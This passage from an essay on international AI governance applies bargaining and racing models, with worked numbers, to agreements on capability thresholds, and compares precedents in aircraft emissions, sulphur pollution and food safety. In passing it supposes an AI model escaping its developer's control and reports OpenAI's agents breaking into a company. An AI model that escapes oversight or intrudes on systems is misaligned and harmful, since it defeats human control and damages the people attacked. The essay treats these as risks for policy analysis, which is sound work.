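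The two kinds combine in a way that limits what better testing can do alone. If the errors are independent, and $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_d$ are the standard deviations for the model's ability and the danger point, the uncertainty about the distance between them is

$$\sqrt{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_d^2}$$

Suppose A and B can measure a model's ability with a standard deviation of 5 tasks, while their uncertainty about the danger point has a standard deviation of 15. The combined uncertainty is 15.8 tasks. A better protocol that halved the measurement error would reduce it only to 15.2. But if A and B knew the danger point with a standard deviation of 2 tasks, the same improvement would reduce the combined uncertainty from 5.4 tasks to 3.2. A shared protocol therefore becomes much more useful once scientists have a good idea of where the danger begins.

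Measuring the models is itself difficult. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports METR's estimate that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The top of the interval is about six and a half times the bottom, which is nearly 11 months of progress if time horizons double every four months. If A and B had agreed to restrict models with time horizons above 24 hours, they could not have told whether this model was covered.

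Measurements of models other than Mythos are also uncertain. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". These intervals come from one organisation using its own method, so they don't include any variation from changing the scoring rules or the harness. Agreeing to use METR's protocol would remove disagreements about method but leave the intervals as wide as they are.

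More long tasks would help, since METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was then using. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did much worse on tasks where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. A model could therefore be past a danger point for work that software can check but well short of one for work that requires judgement.

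In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's account of the update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Better protocols may therefore keep measurement error from growing without reducing it.

Even a precise time horizon can be hard to interpret. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, but that difficulty rose steadily for longer tasks. An AI system can therefore extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A government that estimated how long it had by counting the doublings left before a danger point would sometimes be badly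 wrong.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons measure performance on tidy test tasks, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much weaker performance on real work. If he is right, a model could pass 24 hours on METR's scale and still be far from dangerous in practice. His argument is about how well AI does ordinary research, so it may apply less to hacking, where an attacker needs only one success in many attempts.

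The reaction to Mythos shows how people can disagree about danger even when test scores are similar. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it launched an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on several cyber benchmarks. To resolve this dispute, people would need to find out what attackers can do with each model against real defences. More precise scores would not show that, and the International Network's guide leaves out this kind of evidence.

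### When the danger point moves

In Barrett's theory, the danger point is a physical fact that countries discover, but for cyberattacks it depends on how well people have protected their computers. According to Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?*, Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in a defensive cybersecurity programme. If those partners use it to repair their software, the same model becomes less dangerous to release later.

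Suppose the danger point is 50 tasks today and rises by 5 every three months as defenders fix flaws. The best model completes 40 tasks and improves by 8 every three months.

| Months from now | Best model | Danger point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 50 |
| 3 | 48 | 55 |
| 6 | 56 | 60 |
| 9 | 64 | 65 |
| 12 | 72 | 70 |

A treaty that fixed the threshold at 50 would restrict models from the sixth month, although the danger would begin only around the end of the year. B could reasonably complain about the sales it lost in between. But if the treaty allowed the threshold to rise, A and B would need a common measure of how good their defences were, and B would have a reason to exaggerate its own. The danger point could also fall, for example if criminals became better at using models or hospitals connected more equipment to the internet.

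One advantage of danger points that move is that A can raise its own by repairing hospital software, and it benefits immediately whether or not B does anything. Players in the chip game had no way to protect only themselves. Some of the money A would spend on monitoring B might achieve more if spent on defences.

Early warnings are less reliable when the danger point moves. Barrett and Dannenberg caution that even for the climate, warnings may be false or arrive too late. A serious incident can show that models have become dangerous to one kind of target, such as the company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026. But it is little evidence of how close they are to endangering a better-protected target, and by the time governments meet, the victim's repairs may have changed how dangerous the models are to it.

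### Unequal losses and a prize for winning

Every player in the chip game lost the same €15. If one player would lose only €5, that player's limit would be about 5 chips, so even the range of 145 to 155 would be too wide to make them buy an expensive chip. The other nine could cover the shortfall by buying more. But A can't make up for a release in B by holding its own models back further.

Danger may also begin at different points for different countries. Steel, Mintz-Woo and DesRoches (2023), in *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, describe this for global warming. Above 2°C, frequent flooding could make low-lying islands such as the Maldives uninhabitable, while warnings about the collapse of societies worldwide often refer to 4°C. In the earlier example, A's networks became vulnerable at 45 tasks and B's at 80. Discovering those numbers would give B no reason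 to stop at 45, and might make B less cautious than it was before it knew its own threshold.

Steel and colleagues argue that people overstate such differences, since high warming would threaten wealthy countries too. The same may be true of AI. An attack that closed A's banks and ports could hurt B's exporters, which would bring B's danger point closer to A's.

Communication can help when players are unequal. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which the software made three players in each group poor by forcing them to contribute everything in the first three rounds, leaving the other three rich. The rich players then continued to contribute much less. When players could exchange pledges, the rich signalled that they would make up the difference, and groups avoided disaster far more often. But these players all knew the danger point and wanted to avoid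 it.

A government that hopes to win a race may value winning more than avoiding the danger. Suppose the chip game also paid €20 to any player who bought fewer chips than everyone else. If nine players buy 15 chips each and the tenth buys none, the group falls short of the 150 chips needed to avoid the danger, and everyone loses €15. The tenth player still ends up with €22.75, compared with €12.50 for buying 15 chips like the rest. Knowing the danger point exactly would not stop such a player, because the prize is worth more than the loss.

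Some people think the lead in AI could be very valuable. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study suggesting that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If a leader could use its models to pull further ahead, a government might accept serious damage from cyberattacks in return for a lasting advantage. But a model that escaped its developer's control might not provide that advantage, so finding the point at which control fails could give even a government determined to win a reason to stop there.

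## Can a shared measure make the bargaining harder?

A common protocol can help governments A and B catch each other cheating, which makes a promise of restraint easier to keep. It also gives them more reason to fight over the terms, because if B expects to be bound by a threshold for decades, it will care a great deal about where that threshold is set.

Fearon modeled this problem. He objected to classifying international problems as either coordination games or prisoners' dilemmas, because states that want to cooperate usually face both in turn. They first have to choose among possible agreements, which they rank differently, and then keep the one they chose.

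### Holding out for better terms

In the first phase of Fearon's model, two states choose between two agreements. Each holds out for the agreement it prefers until one of them gives in, and neither gets the benefits of cooperation while they wait. In the second phase, they play the repeated prisoners' dilemma described earlier, and the chosen agreement determines what each gets by complying.

If the states expect neither agreement to last, they have no reason to negotiate seriously, since a state loses nothing by signing at once and ignoring what it signed. If they expect only one to be enforceable, they have no choice between agreements to argue over. Holding out for a preferred agreement makes sense only if both are enforceable.

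Suppose government A wants a threshold of 40 tasks and government B wants 60. As in the earlier restraint game, a government gets 4 a year if it alone cheats, and each gets 2 if both cheat. A threshold of 40 is worth 3.5 a year to A and 2.5 to B, a threshold of 60 reverses those payoffs, and a threshold of 50 is worth 3 to each. Whether a government complies depends on its discount factor, $d$, and the number of years the other takes to notice cheating, $k$. A government that gets 2.5 from the deal complies only if $d^k\ge0.75$, while one that gets 3 needs only $d^k\ge0.5$.

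If $d$ is 0.9 and detection takes four years, $d^k$ is about 0.66. Only the threshold of 50 is enforceable, so A and B may as well settle on it. If a common protocol then cuts detection time to one year, $d^k$ rises to 0.9 and all three thresholds become enforceable, so A can now hope for 40 and B for 60.

They could hold out for a long time. Suppose the compromise of 50 is off the table, since Fearon's model allows only two agreements. Holding out costs A 0.5 a year, because it gets 2 when it could have had 2.5 by giving in. Winning would bring it an extra 1 a year forever, which is worth $1/r$ today, where $r=-\ln 0.9\approx0.105$ is the discount rate. When the bargaining drags on in this model, each state is indifferent between waiting and giving in. If $h$ is the rate at which B gives in, that requires

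$$h\times\frac{1}{r}=0.5$$

so $h=r/2$. The same holds for A, and the expected delay is

$$\frac{1}{r/2+r/2}=\frac{1}{r}\approx9.5\ \text{years}$$

With a discount factor of 0.8, the delay before agreement would be about 4.5 years. More patient parties can enforce an agreement more easily, but they take longer to reach one. The formula doesn't include the time it takes to detect cheating, so better monitoring affects which agreements are worth holding out for but not how long the parties take to agree.

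Fearon thinks that arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union followed this pattern. In the 1950s the Soviets refused inspections on their territory, and US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles used arms talks mainly to win over public opinion. Once satellites made monitoring possible, the two sides negotiated seriously and argued mostly about which missiles to count and how many each side could have.

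When states think monitoring is infeasible, Fearon expects them to discuss how to make it feasible, sign vague agreements, or not bargain at all. The International Network's work on testing looks a little like such a discussion, and the Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds looks like a vague agreement. But governments that were merely unsure of the science would have behaved the same way.

A shared measure does harm in this example only because A and B could have enforced a threshold of 50 without it. If their discount factor were 0.8, four years of undetected cheating would make even the equal deal unenforceable, since $0.8^4\approx0.41$. The protocol would then be an improvement, because it would give them several workable agreements to bargain over instead of none.

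Fearon also acknowledges that standoffs are not inevitable. In one of his examples, winning is 20% better than getting the worse deal, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. The states then agree within a year about 63% of the time, even in the equilibrium with the longest delays. When states know each other's costs and can offer compromises, bargaining models typically predict immediate agreement, and an obvious number such as 50 could help states agree. Deadlines also discourage holding out. Negotiators in the Kennedy Round of trade talks made their key concessions in 1967, just before the American government's authority to negotiate expired. The presence of other parties discourages holding out too, because if ten countries are discussing an AI threshold, nine can threaten to go ahead without the tenth.

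A shared measure might even shorten the talks. When two states don't know how much a failure to agree would hurt the other, each may hold out to show that it wouldn't be hurt much. If A and B jointly tested how well their hospitals and power companies could withstand an attack, they would have less need to learn this by waiting. Testing only the AI models wouldn't give them that information.

### Why governments shade what they report

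So far, A and B have each known which threshold they prefer, but in practice they may need each other's evidence to work that out. Morrow's *Modeling the forms of international cooperation* combines this need for information with a disagreement over which agreement to choose. Applied to a choice between a strict threshold and a loose one, the model works as follows.

1. Chance puts the states in one of three situations. Both would do better with the strict threshold, both would do better with the loose one, or each would do better with a different one.
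2. Each state receives a private clue about which situation they are in.
3. The states may send messages, which cost nothing and bind nobody.
4. Each state chooses strict or loose. Whatever the situation, both would rather match than not.

Suppose B's testers discover that models become dangerous at lower scores than people thought. If B reports this, A will believe it and both will choose the strict threshold. If B says its tests found nothing worrying, both will choose the loose one. B gets a payoff of 4 if both choose the threshold it prefers and 2 if both choose the other.

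Let $q$ be the probability that the strict threshold would be better for B as well as for A. B expects a payoff of $4q+2(1-q)=2+2q$ from an honest report and $2q+4(1-q)=4-2q$ from a reassuring one. An honest report is better for B only if $q$ is more than half, so if B thinks the strict threshold probably suits only A, it does better to hide what it found.

A can work this out too, so it stops believing B's reassuring reports, including the true ones. The two governments may then choose a threshold that is worse for both, because neither can use what the other knows.

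Morrow concludes that an arrangement can solve the distributional problem or the informational one, but not both. For example, A and B could avoid arguing over the threshold by letting A choose it. B would accept A's choice, since it would rather share a threshold than use a different one. But B would withhold any evidence that A could use to favour itself, so A would choose with less information. They could instead ask their scientists to pool their knowledge, but B's scientists would be candid only as long as their government expected to like what A did with the results.

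This could make testing less useful as soon as governments start to discuss a threshold, because B can skew its reports during the negotiations without breaking any agreement.

However, the messages in this model are only claims, whereas A can rerun a test under a shared protocol. If B reports that its AI model completes 45 tasks and A gets 60 from the same AI model, B would have to explain the difference. A common measure therefore limits what B can misreport, provided that A has access to the AI model. B can still exaggerate how much a pause would cost its developer, or withhold a better elicitation method. A and B would have to discuss both to decide how much risk is acceptable, so the hardest part of the negotiation still depends on trust, even with a shared protocol.

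Shading is also less of a problem if the danger threatens both countries equally. Suppose B's testers found signs that a model could escape its developer's control, and B thought there was a 90% chance that both governments would then want the strict threshold. An honest report would be worth 3.8 to B and a reassuring one only 2.2.

### Choosing rules before anyone knows who benefits

Governments might find it easier to agree on a threshold if they didn't know which of them it would restrict. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their own characteristics from them so that they can't rig the rules in their favour (Liberty Fund, 2013). According to Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals*, the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that people are uncertain in reality about how a rule will affect their own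 position, and that this greatly increases the scope for agreement.

Buchanan's standard example, described in another Econlib essay, is liability for accidents. People know a lot about themselves, but not whether they will cause the next accident or be its victim, so they can agree on a rule that seems reasonable for both roles. Young (1991), in *Political leadership and regime formation*, applies the idea to bargaining between states, describing a "veil of uncertainty" that arises when parties can't easily predict how an arrangement will affect their interests over time.

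Suppose a proposed rule requires whichever country has the most capable model to let the other inspect it. Each year the leader loses 1, because inspectors may learn its trade secrets, and the other country gains 3 from the warning. If A and B each think they have an even chance of leading, each expects a gain of

$$0.5\times3-0.5\times1=1$$

and both accept. If a shared test then shows that B leads, B expects to lose 1 and refuses.

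B's refusal depends on how long the rule and the lead will last. Suppose the lead has a 20% chance of changing hands each year. Over ten years, B can expect to lead for about 6.2 years and trail for about 3.8, so the rule is worth about $3\times3.8-6.2\approx5$ to it, ignoring discounting. B would reject a one-year rule but accept a ten-year one. If the chance is only 5%, B can expect to lead for about 8.3 of the ten years. It would then lose about 3 overall under the ten-year rule and reject that as well.

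Fearon's argument is that a longer agreement gives each side more to gain by holding out. But a longer agreement also makes it harder to tell whom it will favour, and this veil of uncertainty can make the two sides readier to agree. If the lead in AI often changes hands, A and B might do best to negotiate a long agreement. If they expect a leader to use its models to pull further ahead, the leader has little need for protection against falling behind, so a long agreement only gives each side more reason to hold out.

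The argument assumes that governments don't already know who is ahead. The United States and China don't need a joint test to learn that American models lead, since Epoch AI has already estimated the gap at about seven months. A common measure would reveal more to countries whose developers are closer together. Governments might also be able to share methods without ranking anyone. The International Network, for example, didn't name the models in its joint exercise on agents. But a threshold eventually has to apply to a particular model, and then its developer and home government will know how it affects them.

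Governments also know a lot about their interests without any ranking. A country with no advanced AI developers, for example, won't worry that next year's threshold might restrict its companies.

### What rivals do when they learn who is ahead

Knowing who leads could also affect how safely countries build AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$ and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c-s$ wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI wins and works safely, $1-e$ if a rival's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, where $e$ measures the enmity between teams.

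Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader chooses a safety level of $s$, the other team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than $s-\Delta$. Doing so is worth about $s-\Delta$ to that team, whereas letting the leader win is worth $(1-e)s$. To keep its lead, the leader has to lower $s$ until the two are equal, which gives

$$s=\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

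or full safety if $\Delta$ is at least as large as $e$. When enmity is 1, a lead of 0.3 leaves a 70% chance of disaster, while a lead of 1 or more leaves none. A test that revealed a wide gap would be reassuring, and one that revealed a close race would be dangerous.

The teams don't know in advance which they will discover. Armstrong and colleagues assume each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and some upper limit, and their formulas give the average chance of disaster.

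| What the two teams know | Upper limit 2, enmity 1 | Upper limit 1, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 42% |

Teams that know only their own capability skimp on safety when they are weak, in case the other team is stronger, while teams that know both capabilities do so when the race is close. Revealing a rival's capability raises the risk in the second column and lowers it in the third, where the teams are less hostile and skimping on safety can make up for more of any difference in ability.

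The model assumes that the highest score wins for certain and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax both assumptions. They add a number $m$ for how decisive a lead is. If one state's score is $x$ higher than the other's, it wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-mx)}$$

With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52% of the time if $m$ is 1 and 65% if $m$ is 6. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners adds little to a state's chance of winning, so even states that know the race is close have less reason to cut them.

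In an illustration with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than private knowledge when $m$ is below 6, and more dangerous when it is above 6. Complete ignorance is always at least as safe as private knowledge. If the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, the race becomes more dangerous whatever the states know, because each state has less control over the risk and does less to reduce it.

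Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with races from the Cold War. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force already believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviets had 4. An accurate shared count might have prevented some of this buildup. But the Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite publicly showed that the two countries were closely matched, and the United States sped up its own programme.

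These cases support the model only weakly. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one example for each combination of public or private knowledge and large or small gaps, and building more missiles isn't the same as building each one less safely. In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

The effect of a wide gap also depends on enmity. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which analyses when states use a technology before making it safe, finds that a moderately hostile state that is behind will hold off unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite work by Stafford and others in which a wider gap makes the race riskier if enmity is high, since a desperate government might release whatever it has.

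A common test is most likely to make the race between A and B more dangerous if a small lead is decisive, each would hate to see the other win, and the test shows that they are close. That doesn't necessarily make an agreement harder to reach, because in Fearon's model states hold out for less time when going without one is worse for them. A frightening race could therefore push A and B to settle, though the danger is greatest while they are still negotiating.

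### One year ahead

Suppose A and B now each have a leading developer and equally good defences. They know that one country's best model completes 60 of the 100 cyber tasks and the other's completes 48, but they don't know which country has the better model. Models gain about 12 tasks a year, so one country is about a year ahead.

The governments are negotiating a threshold above which neither country may release a model. Better models benefit users in both countries, but the expected harm rises quickly above 54 tasks. Before counting competition between their developers, each country gains $4 billion a year from a threshold of 48, $8 billion from 54 and $4 billion from 60. A threshold of 48 removes the leader's advantage, because both countries can release equally capable models. At 54, the leader takes $6 billion a year in business from the other country, and at 60 it takes $12 billion.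 Without an agreement, the leader rushes out its best model with weaker safeguards, which costs each country $3 billion more than a threshold of 60 would.

| Threshold | Leader's payoff | Other country's payoff | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 tasks | $4 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| 54 tasks | $14 billion | $2 billion | $8 billion |
| 60 tasks | $16 billion | −$8 billion | $4 billion |
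| No agreement | $13 billion | −$11 billion | $1 billion |

Before the test, each government thinks it has an even chance of leading, so it expects the average payoff. A and B both propose 54.

The common test then shows that B is ahead. B proposes 60, which would let its developer sell its best model. A proposes 48, which would remove B's lead. B would rather have no agreement than accept 48, since it gets $13 billion without one. Both governments would still accept either 54 or 60, but they no longer want the same threshold.

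If B thinks it leads with probability $p$, it expects $16p-8(1-p)=24p-8$ from a threshold of 60 and $14p+2(1-p)=12p+2$ from 54, so it prefers 60 only when $p$ is above five-sixths, or about 83%. By a similar calculation, A prefers 48 to 54 only when it thinks its own chance of leading is below one-sixth. Both keep proposing 54 as long as neither is that sure who leads.

A rough test could therefore leave them in agreement. If they used only 25 tasks and B's model scored 12 percentage points higher, the chance that B really led would be about 81%, and both would still propose 54. The same gap on 100 tasks would raise that chance above 99%, and their proposals would differ. In the experiments on danger points, players cooperated better when they had more precise information, but here more precise information about who leads makes A and B disagree.

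A and B could sign an agreement at 54 before running the test. Once the results were in, B would regret not having asked for 60. But if A would notice cheating immediately and abandon the agreement, B would still comply, because it would get $14 billion, compared with $13 billion without an agreement. That $1 billion difference depends on how dangerous the race would be. If a one-year lead is large enough for B to win without cutting corners, as it could be in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, having no agreement might be worth $15 billion to B. B would then leave the agreement, even though the same test result could have made the race safer.

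If A and B run the test before signing, they can still make a trade. A threshold of 54 instead of 60 is worth $10 billion a year to A and costs B only $2 billion. A could offer B something worth $5 billion, such as better access to its market, and both would do better than at 60. After the test they at least know that A has to pay B, though B has a reason to exaggerate how much the lower threshold would cost it.

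## What happened in other fields when the measure came before or after the threshold?

Long before advanced AI, governments negotiating over dangerous and polluting technologies sometimes agreed on how to measure the problem before arguing about a limit, and sometimes chose the limit first. The four cases below differ in that order and in who would have borne the burden of a strict limit.

| Case | What governments measured | Who would pay for a strict limit | Order |
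|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carbon dioxide | Fuel burned in cruise flight, adjusted for size | Makers of older models, mainly Airbus and Boeing | Measure in 2012, limit in 2016 |
| Sulphur pollution in Europe | Sulphur emitted or crossing borders, later the damage it did | Countries with high emissions | Monitoring in the 1970s, a flat cut in 1985, limits based on damage in 1994 |
| Ractopamine, a livestock feed additive | Safe daily intake and residues in meat | Farmers and exporters who use it | Expert assessment from 2004, limits in 2012 |
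| Underground nuclear tests | Explosive yield | The American and Soviet weapons programmes | Limit in 1974, agreed methods of measurement in 1990 |

### Aircraft: ten options on one scale

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, spent six years on a carbon dioxide standard for new aircraft. Its environmental committee split the work into two phases, deciding first how to measure an aircraft's fuel efficiency and then how efficient an aircraft had to be (Arrowsmith and Windhoffer, 2016, *The CAEP/10 Recommendation on a New ICAO Aeroplane CO2 Emissions Standard*). According to ICAO's *New progress on aircraft CO2 standard* (2012), the committee agreed unanimously on the metric in July 2012. It approved the detailed test procedure the following February.

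The metric starts with the fuel an aircraft burns per kilometre in steady cruise, averaged over three weights. ICCT's *International Civil Aviation Organization's CO2 certification requirement for new aircraft* (2013), from a research group on clean transport, gives the adjustment for size:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{kilograms of fuel per kilometre}}{(\text{floor area in square metres})^{0.24}}$$

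An aircraft that burns 3 kg of fuel per kilometre and has 100 square metres of floor area scores $3/100^{0.24}\approx0.99$. A stretched version with 20% more floor area could burn about 4% more fuel and get the same score. The limit on the score rises with an aircraft's maximum take-off weight.

The committee then considered ten possible lines, numbered from 1 (weakest) to 10 (strictest). Transport & Environment, a campaign group, published the positions that the main parties took on large aircraft before the decisive meeting in February 2016. The last row gives the result reported in *ICAO's CO2 Standard for New Aircraft*, a paper by ICSA, a coalition of environmental groups.

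| | New designs | Models already in production |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental groups | 10 | 10 |
| United States | 9 | 8 to 9 |
| European Union | 7 or above | 6 or above |
| Manufacturers | 6 | 2 |
| **Result** | **8.5** | **7** |

The bargaining was hard even though everyone accepted the metric. Reuters reported that the Europeans refused to go above 6 for large models in production, while the United States and Canada refused to go below 7 and at one stage didn't rule out breaking off the talks. A strict limit could have forced Airbus to give its A380 new engines and might have ended production of Boeing's 747-8.

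The shared scale let both sides see how far apart they were and settle on 8.5, which wasn't one of the original ten options. They could also bargain over timing. The Americans got their minimum of 7 for models in production, but most of those models don't have to meet it until 2028. ICSA suspects the delay was meant to protect the A380 and a version of the Boeing 767. ICAO (2016) announced that the committee's 170 experts had recommended the standard unanimously, and International Airport Review's *ICAO Council adopts new CO2 emissions standard for aircraft* (2017) reported that ICAO's governing council adopted it the next year.

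The limit demanded very little, so this case is weaker evidence for measuring first than it appears. Airlines want to save fuel, so manufacturers were making aircraft more efficient anyway. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Control of Air Pollution From Airplanes and Airplane Engines* (2021) calls the US version of the standard "technology following". The agency expected nearly all American aircraft to comply by 2028 even if ICAO had never acted, and projected no reduction in emissions beyond preventing future designs from getting worse. Easy compliance could therefore explain the agreement just as well as the shared metric does.

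The committee had also settled part of the threshold while it was still working on the measure. At the February 2013 meeting that approved the test procedure, it decided to consider only technology that had already flown. ICSA argues that this decision ruled out an ambitious limit three years later. ICAO therefore did not reach a purely technical agreement first and a political one later.

The metric had weaknesses that mattered more once a limit depended on it. Manufacturers already sell the same aircraft with different certified maximum weights, because airports charge by weight. ICCT calculated that lowering the certified weight by 5% on paper would improve an aircraft's margin against the limit by about 1.5%, without saving any fuel. The metric also gives little credit for using lighter materials, which ICSA considers one of the basic ways to save fuel.

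More encouragingly for people who want thresholds to last, trade gave countries a reason to adopt this one. EPA explains that without an American standard, American manufacturers might have needed a foreign authority to certify their aircraft before they could sell them abroad. Once other large markets had adopted the limit, a country that stayed out would have hurt its own manufacturers immediately. The agreement was therefore close to Stein's definition of self-enforcing, even though it set a threshold. The incentive worked because the limit was cheap to meet and access to foreign markets was valuable.

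The standard has also become stricter. ICAO's *New aircraft will face stricter environmental standards* (2026) announced a limit for new designs that is 10% stricter and applies from 2031. Flying's *ICAO Adopts Stricter CO2, Noise Standards for New Aircraft* explains that from 2035 the old limit for new designs will essentially become the limit for models in production. Governments didn't need a new metric to tighten the limit, but they still took ten years to do it.

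### Sulphur: a round number, then a model

Sulphur from power stations and factories can fall as acid rain in another country. In the early 1970s, scientists from Finland and other Nordic countries formed a group to study how far the sulphur travelled. According to Syke, the Finnish Environment Institute, they found that European countries' emissions affected one another's air quality. Their work helped bring about monitoring programmes and the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution.

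Monitoring gave countries a reason to negotiate, since a government is unlikely to pay for cleaner power stations at home or abroad if it doesn't know whose sulphur is damaging its lakes. But monitoring didn't determine how much each country should cut. In the Helsinki Protocol of 1985, the parties all agreed to the same minimum cut of 30% from 1980 levels by 1993.

The flat cut was easy to settle on because everybody could understand it and nobody had to agree on the value of a lake. But it ignored large differences between countries, including how much they had already done and where their sulphur landed. Parties could also choose which measure to cut, either their emissions or their "transboundary fluxes", the sulphur that crossed their borders. A large country could in principle meet the flux target by moving its dirtiest plants further inland.

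Most of the parties reported meeting the target by 1993, and some had cut much more. The flat percentage may have pushed them to act, or they may have signed because they were already planning such cuts. Countries also suffer from some of their own sulphur, which gives them a reason to cut emissions regardless of what their neighbours do. The closure of old factories in eastern Europe after 1989 probably lowered emissions too.

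The next agreement, the Oslo Protocol of 1994, set different limits for different countries. It drew on "critical loads", the amounts of pollution that an area can receive without observable damage. Sands and Galizzi (2012), in *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, trace this approach to a 1988 protocol on nitrogen oxides. Negotiators also had RAINS, a computer model from the research institute IIASA. IIASA ran it in "optimization" mode, in which the user chooses how much protection nature should get and the model calculates the cheapest cuts that provide it.

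A made-up example shows what such a model adds. Suppose countries C and D each emit 100,000 tonnes of sulphur. Half of C's sulphur lands on a group of sensitive lakes, but only a tenth of D's does. Removing 1,000 tonnes costs $1 million in C and $3 million in D.

| | Flat 30% cut | Cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|
| C's cut | 30,000 tonnes | 36,000 tonnes |
| D's cut | 30,000 tonnes | None |
| Less sulphur reaching the lakes | 18,000 tonnes | 18,000 tonnes |
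| Cost to C | $30 million | $36 million |
| Cost to D | $90 million | $0 |

The lakes get the same protection for $36 million instead of $120 million. But C now pays $6 million more so that D can save $90 million, and may well object. D could pay C $10 million and leave both better off than under the flat cut. As in Krasner's telecommunications cases, they might still fight over how to split the gain.

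Negotiators also couldn't use the model to determine how much damage to accept. The parties to the Oslo Protocol promised to keep pollution within critical loads only in the long term and accepted looser national limits in the meantime. The decision about how quickly to close the gap depended on how much governments were willing to spend.

The protocol (United Nations, 1994) notes that scientific knowledge was still developing and that the parties would have to take this into account when they reviewed their obligations. It also acknowledges that many countries had already taken measures that reduced their sulphur emissions. After several years of cuts, these governments knew much more about the costs than they had in 1985, and this experience may have helped them accept unequal limits as much as the model did.

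In the sulphur talks, countries set a crude limit after basic monitoring, and they started cutting emissions before they had a much better measure of damage. They set a more careful limit after they had that measure. The talks therefore don't fit a simple choice between measuring first and setting a threshold first.

### Ractopamine: an assessment that half the voters rejected

Ractopamine makes pigs and cattle grow leaner meat. Small amounts remain in the meat, so the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN body that sets food standards, considered how much residue to allow. It relied on a separate committee of independent experts for the science and left the decision to its member governments. This arrangement strictly separated risk assessment from risk management.

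According to the trade publication eFeedLink (2012), the experts confirmed in 2004, 2006 and 2010 that meat from treated animals was safe for people. Proposed limits reached the last of Codex's eight steps in 2008 (*Codex focus on science in ractopamine debate*, 2012), but governments then held them up for four years. The limits passed in July 2012 by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*.

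The limits for ractopamine are 10 micrograms per kilogram in muscle, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney, according to 3tres3's *UN food safety body sets limits on ractopamine*. Experts setting limits like these start from an acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can eat every day for life without appreciable risk. If this were 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight, a 60 kg person could take in 60 micrograms a day. At the limits, that is the amount in 6 kg of pork muscle, 1.5 kg of liver or about 670 grams of kidney. A country whose people eat a lot of kidney would therefore have more reason to worry than one whose people eat mostly muscle meat.

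The European Union objected to the first step of this calculation. Its food safety authority had reviewed the expert committee's work and concluded that the data were too weak to derive any acceptable intake, without which no one could calculate a safe residue. The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) maintained that risks to human health "cannot be ruled out". A government that objects on these grounds can't accept any limit above zero.

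In terms of the earlier example, governments A and B had agreed on how to produce the measure, but A didn't believe the result of 60. The expert assessment done before the negotiations therefore didn't amount to a shared measure.

### The WTO's "appropriate level of protection"

Codex limits are voluntary, but they matter in trade disputes because of a World Trade Organization treaty, the Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures. The treaty covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from threats such as contaminated food and pests. Each member can choose its own "appropriate level of protection", which, according to the treaty, many members call the "acceptable level of risk".

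WTO members have agreed on how a government must justify a food safety rule without agreeing on how safe food must be. A rule that conforms to a Codex standard is presumed to comply with the treaty. A member may be stricter, but needs a scientific justification and a proper assessment of the risk. It must not restrict trade more than its chosen level of protection requires, and it must not treat similar risks very differently without good reason if the result is discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade. When the scientific evidence is insufficient, a member may adopt a provisional rule while it looks for more.

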